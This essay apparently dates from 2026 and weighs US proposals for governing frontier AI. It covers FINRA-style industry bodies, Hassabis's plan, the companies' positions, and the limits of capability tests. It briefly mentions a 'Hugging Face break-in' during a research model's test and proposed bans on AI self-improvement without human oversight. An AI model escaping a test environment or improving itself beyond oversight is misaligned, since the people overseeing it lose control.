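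| What a breach costs | Bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit | Fines, suspension of the model or expulsion | The right to sell the model | Fines, a recall or a ban |

The usual model for an industry-run body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains how it works. Every brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade. FINRA writes the rules on matters such as record-keeping and the treatment of customers, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, can reject them. A minor change takes effect immediately and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it, while a full rewrite often takes a few months. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or ban them for good. A firm can appeal to FINRA itself, then to the SEC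 and finally to a federal court.

Lawyers call FINRA a self-regulatory organisation, but brokerages can't opt out of it. It has much more power than the signatories of the Joint Commitment have given anyone. FINRA can put a brokerage out of business itself, whereas INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, depended on a separate regulator to close a plant.

Thomas wants Congress to turn the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, into an AI equivalent of FINRA under a new federal agency. If a model scored above a set level on the Forum's test for biological danger, the developer would have to run further tests before release, and the Forum could block the model if the results were poor. If the developer released it anyway, the Forum could suspend it. A quick suspension would probably be enough to make companies like Alder and Birch delay, because they would lose the sales they rushed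 to get.

Under a proposal called "regulatory markets", a developer would need approval from one licensed auditor before release. Thomas objects that the public expert group would have to repeat the auditors' tests to know whether the results were valid. This is only partly true, because the group could repeat a random sample of the tests, as engineers did in Gujarat. A more serious problem is that auditors might compete for clients by being lenient.

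Another version protects developers from lawsuits if they join a private body that the government has certified. If the body loses its certificate because of one member's safety failure, every member loses the protection, so members have a reason to monitor each other. But a developer that expects to go bankrupt after a catastrophe anyway would gain little from the protection.

### Hassabis's plan and what became of it

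Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). The industry would provide most of its funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. A model would count as "frontier" if it scored above a threshold on the body's benchmarks. Other models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

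At first, companies would voluntarily submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The companies would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

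The requirement of "up to" 30 days is weak, because a company could hand over its model two days before launch and still comply. Hassabis also gave no date or measure of success for moving to compulsory tests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said he understood the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*.

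Many people in the industry liked the idea. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that the heads of the other major labs agreed "at a high level". He also said he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

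Kahn reports that the White House considered a version of the plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. It would have put the new body under the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to organisations of this kind. That is a good legal reason for choosing the SEC, but the agency is a poor technical fit because its staff are experts in securities, not biological weapons.

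In the week of 17 August, Mark Zuckerberg telephoned Trump to raise concerns about a national AI regulator. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early September the White House was choosing between a FINRA-style body and a voluntary scheme modelled on film ratings. Constantin argues that proposals for binding review tend to become voluntary after companies talk to the government. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove that the calls caused the changes, because the administration had its own objections to licensing AI.

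The Joint Commitment at the end of September didn't create a standards body. The signatories' regular meetings could eventually lead to one like Hassabis's, but the signatories can't test a model or stop its release just by meeting.

In his essay, Hassabis wanted a model to pass somebody else's test, but Google's own policy paper would leave much of the judging to the developer. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's proposed Federal AI Regulation Organization, which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Developers would certify their own models before releasing anything significantly more capable. Accounting firms or similar auditors would audit them once a year, at first mainly to check whether each company had followed its own process.

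### What the other companies want

In a framework published in June 2026, Anthropic called for a new agency with the power to test frontier models and block any release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the agency to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and notes that it could block releases from its first day. Anthropic would also accept random assignment of assessors, which was one of the reforms in Gujarat. It opposes any federal law that overrides state laws unless that law is at least as strong as its own proposal.

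In November Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, puts evaluators inside the labs and lets the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan is consistent with Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause alone, because a law would bind its rivals too.

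In September, OpenAI called for mandatory rules. It supports capability thresholds, independent testing and incident reporting, and wants every state law to require independent audits while Congress works out a national standard. Pielemeier and colleagues note that OpenAI would make CAISI the government's main tester but doesn't say whether CAISI should be able to stop a release. An agency without that power could find a serious danger and still have to rely on the company to act.

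In a post on 8 December, *AI safety can't wait* (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called on Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would let the government stop the release of any frontier model it considers too dangerous. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that government testers would examine models before release and that cloud companies would have to know which customers were using AI models. Smith also suggested that by 2029 or 2030 the most powerful computers for AI might belong in a national laboratory rather than at a company like Microsoft.

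Microsoft had already proposed government licences in 2023 for powerful models and the data centres that train them, so its position is less of a change than the headlines suggest. It also says government tests should add to a company's internal controls rather than replace them. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, welcomed the proposal and described "a broad consensus" for mandatory testing, according to Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*.

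Meta departs from that consensus by rejecting review before release. It argues that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. It proposes instead that companies give the government models and technical staff while training is still under way. Officials would see a model earlier than under Hassabis's plan, but they could do little with what they learned.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft still need Congress to act. Meanwhile, the government has restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI without published rules, so companies can't know in advance what would satisfy it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat rivals equally. Smith considered the security concern about Anthropic's model genuine but thought Washington was regulating frontier AI without the tools it needed (Fortune, 2026).

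### The case for self-regulation

The White House mainly argues that developers know their own systems best, which nobody disputes. Supporters add that companies can change their rules faster than Congress can, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident.

Londono, writing for Cato, considers the Joint Commitment a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions open. A voluntary standard appeals to libertarians because a company can drop a test that turns out to be useless, while a legislature may leave a bad rule in force for years.

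Founders of smaller companies worry about who will write the rules. In 2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator and more than a hundred AI start-ups opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. Andrew Ng, who has founded several AI companies, argued in 2023 that some large firms were stoking fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Cohere, a Canadian developer, made the question of who defines the rules the title of its 2026 response to the larger companies' proposals.

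David Sacks, Trump's adviser, shares this suspicion. Axios reported in December that he had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. In July, however, he had said that Hassabis's plan had merit and was better than direct government regulation. These positions fit better with a concern mainly about government power than with one about large companies writing the rules, since Hassabis would let the largest developers help design the tests.

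*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. A president could use such a regulator to block a company's model for political reasons. The Pentagon's unlawful retaliation against Anthropic makes this fear realistic.

But the Pentagon did this without an AI agency, and so did the officials who restricted Anthropic's models in June. Self-regulation doesn't take these powers away from the government. A law could limit them by stating what counts as too dangerous, requiring officials to give reasons, and letting a company appeal to a court. Congress could also give the agency's leaders fixed terms, although the president's ability to dismiss such officials has been in dispute.

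### The case against it

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, has made the critics' case in two Brookings Institution articles. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the Joint Commitment lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he is concerned with making labs take decisions in the public interest. The two problems are connected because a company that decides what its auditor examines can steer the audit away from its most profitable decisions.

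Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* (2026) reports on campaign groups that don't want technology billionaires to "regulate themselves" and urge lawmakers to listen to independent experts. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, is among the politicians who side with the critics.

The critics also object that the public has no say. Hassabis's board would have seats for technical experts and open-source developers, but he mentioned none for workers, customers or people whose data the models use. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want civil society, creators and users to help write the rules. They reject both self-regulation led only by industry and strict approval of every powerful system before release. A public seat on the board might change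 which dangers the board tests for, though it would not make a test for dangerous biology more accurate.

Critics of self-regulation may also distrust the companies that ask for laws. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say AI needs no regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah and Sacks both distrust these companies' proposals but disagree about whether the government should regulate AI.

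A voluntary scheme also has no power over a company that refuses to take part. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the Joint Commitment needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. This criticism is narrower than Wheeler's because the paper accepts that the companies could do much of the work, as long as somebody else could make them finish it.

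### Whether a government can gain the expertise

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI show that a government can hire good testers, but it may struggle to keep enough of them. Kahn reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. If the government won't hire people from AI companies, it will exclude many of those who know how to train a frontier model.

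Government pay is also a problem. Thomas argues that an industry body could offer market wages because government salary limits would not apply to it. But Congress can change those limits, and it already lets the SEC and several banking regulators pay more than most federal agencies do. A government regulator can also charge the industry for its costs, as New York's new AI office will. It would still struggle to match what an AI company offers its best researchers, but it would need fewer of them, because testing a model takes far fewer people than building one.

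In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest scholarships for students who agree to work as evaluators afterwards, and stable careers so that evaluation is not just a step towards a job at an AI company. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised the government's standards institute on AI. Their plan is sensible but slow, because a student who starts a degree in 2027 won't be testing models until about 2030.

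Nguyen and colleagues also argue that experts are of little use without access to companies' models. Companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. The proposal would require each company to sign a multi-year agreement to provide both funding and access to its models, including internal ones, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either.

A new agency would need to know enough to recognise a weak test and to ask for the records behind a suspicious result, which METR has done with a small staff. Defenders of self-regulation are right that the agency would know less than the companies for some time, but it could do this work without knowing more about OpenAI's model than OpenAI does.

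### Whether an industry body can discipline its largest members

FINRA's record with large firms is mixed at best. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major banks. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules properly. FINRA can label a brokerage "restricted" to warn investors, but it didn't apply the label to any firm in the first year. Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting that identified at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms on investors' disputes with brokers, so it isn't neutral, but it worked from public records that FINRA could also see.

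An AI body would have even more reason than FINRA to be lenient. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, or about $430,000 per member, so expelling an average firm would barely affect its finances. An AI body with the same budget and a dozen equal members would depend on each for about $108 million. The largest developers would probably pay more than that, and they would also supply many of the experts.

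Expelling a large AI company would also harm its customers. Hospitals, banks and government offices that rely on OpenAI's models would object if they suddenly lost access. A threat to suspend one new model while the older ones stayed on sale would be much more believable.

A scandal in the 1990s shows why an industry body needs a public agency above it. Dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that dealers in many heavily traded shares almost never used odd eighths, which kept the gap between the buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5 cents. Someone who bought and then sold 1,000 shares could lose an extra $125. FINRA's predecessor, the industry body the dealers belonged to, had failed to stop this, so the SEC made it give the public seats on its board.

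Christie and Schultz found the pattern because share prices were public. If an AI body kept its test results confidential, outsiders would be much less likely to notice that it was treating its largest members leniently. If it published at least which models it had tested and how many it had delayed, they would have something to check.

Nguyen and colleagues don't think independent board members are enough, since the members' interests may change. Under their proposal, AI companies would not fund the writing of standards. They would instead pay for shared testing equipment and software, and independent institutions would run the evaluations. Companies could then no longer threaten to withdraw funding from the people who define "safe", but punishing anyone would still require a law.

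Thomas replies that a small membership makes supervision easier. The SEC has to watch thousands of brokers, and the fraudster Bernie Madoff hid among them, whereas an AI agency could watch a dozen companies closely. He is right that fewer companies are easier to watch, but FINRA's difficulty with large firms has often been punishing them.

### Whether the rules would favour incumbents

Suppose tests, audits and paperwork cost a developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but half for a start-up that brings in $40 million, and most such start-ups would have to give up. If the rules covered only companies that spend at least $1 billion training a model, the same $20 million would add 2% or less to the training cost, which is unlikely to stop a company that could raise $1 billion.

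The threshold at which the rules apply therefore matters more than their length. Thomas similarly says that frontier models already cost billions in computing power, so the cost of compliance does little more to protect existing companies from competition. Hassabis and Microsoft would both limit testing to frontier models. Even SB 1047, which the start-ups opposed, mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Many founders still feared that it would discourage larger companies from sharing models that start-ups rely on.

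A high spending threshold can miss dangerous models. When the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, he argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. Hassabis's benchmarks would work better than a spending limit here because they measure what a model can do, so they would catch a dangerous model that was cheap to train. They would also bring a small company under the rules as soon as it built a highly capable model.

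Incumbents can benefit in less obvious ways. A company with a model already on sale keeps earning money during a 30-day review, but a newcomer with only one model earns nothing until the review ends. Hassabis also wrote that the label "Frontier Lab" would carry "significant prestige", so companies might use it in their advertising. And if the leading developers help write the first tests, they may leave out, perhaps unintentionally, dangers that their own models handle badly. A supervising agency could correct the disadvantage to newcomers by reviewing their models sooner, and the gaps in the tests by letting outsiders propose additions.

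Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, thinks the company's proposals look like "pulling up the ladder" on smaller rivals. However, Microsoft would exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to spare smaller developers rules they couldn't meet. The exemption weakens the criticism, but it also weakens the safety argument for the proposals, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

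Zuckerberg has lobbied against regulation, though Meta would have good reason to welcome it if it simply protected large companies. One explanation is that Meta has been trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, so a rule that slowed everyone down would hurt it more. This supports part of Sacks's suspicion, since the companies asking for strict rules are mostly ahead, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad. Strict inspections might also help an airline with a good safety record, and passengers would benefit too.

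### Vague dangers and unready tests

The proposals are weakest on what a regulator should forbid. Microsoft wants to keep private companies from building AI designed to break encryption, and from "autonomous recursive self-improvement with unlimited compute", in which AI builds ever more capable AI without meaningful human oversight. The scope of the first ban depends on what "designed" means. A model trained to be good at mathematics might find a way to break a code although nobody designed it for that, and cryptographers look for weaknesses in codes to fix them. The second ban, taken literally, would cover nobody, because no company has unlimited computing power.

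In November Altman proposed safeguards at successive thresholds of capability, along with limits, adjusted over time, on how intelligent AI may become compared with humans. He acknowledged that interpreting the standards would require judgment. But intelligence is not a single quantity, and a model may be far better than any person at programming and still make elementary mistakes in other tasks. A regulator could more easily enforce a limit on a particular ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help.

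Tests for particular abilities have problems too. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", since models outgrow the benchmarks and testers often don't report how uncertain their results are. A mistake costs more once a test can stop a release. Suppose companies submit 50 models a year, of which 2 are too dangerous to release. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones:

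- Dangerous models stopped: 2 × 80% = 1.6
- Safe models stopped: 48 × 10% = 4.8

Three-quarters of the models that the regulator stops are safe, and a dangerous one still gets through about every two and a half years. This could be a good tradeoff if stopping a model means another month of testing and the danger is a pandemic. It would be a bad one if the regulator banned each flagged model permanently, or if people took a pass as proof of safety.

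Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single version of a model, and would call the early results provisional. This approach suits products that change every few weeks, but it has the same weakness as a policy audit. A regulator would probably need to test models as well, and to give the tests more weight as they improve.

National borders limit each proposal as well. A rule on what companies may sell in the United States would apply to foreign developers that want American customers, but Kahn points out that it would not apply to a government that builds a model for its own army. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allies would accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards, and propose reserving seats for allied governments. Any body with early access to every leading model would also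 be a prime target for spies.

A 30-day review before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either, because the break-in happened during a test of a research model. Amodei's plan comes closer to addressing this because it covers training and places evaluators inside the company. Nguyen and colleagues also want access to internal models. An outside body could seldom intervene fast enough during such a test, but it could require developers to stop a test whenever a serious alert goes unexplained, and punish those that continue.
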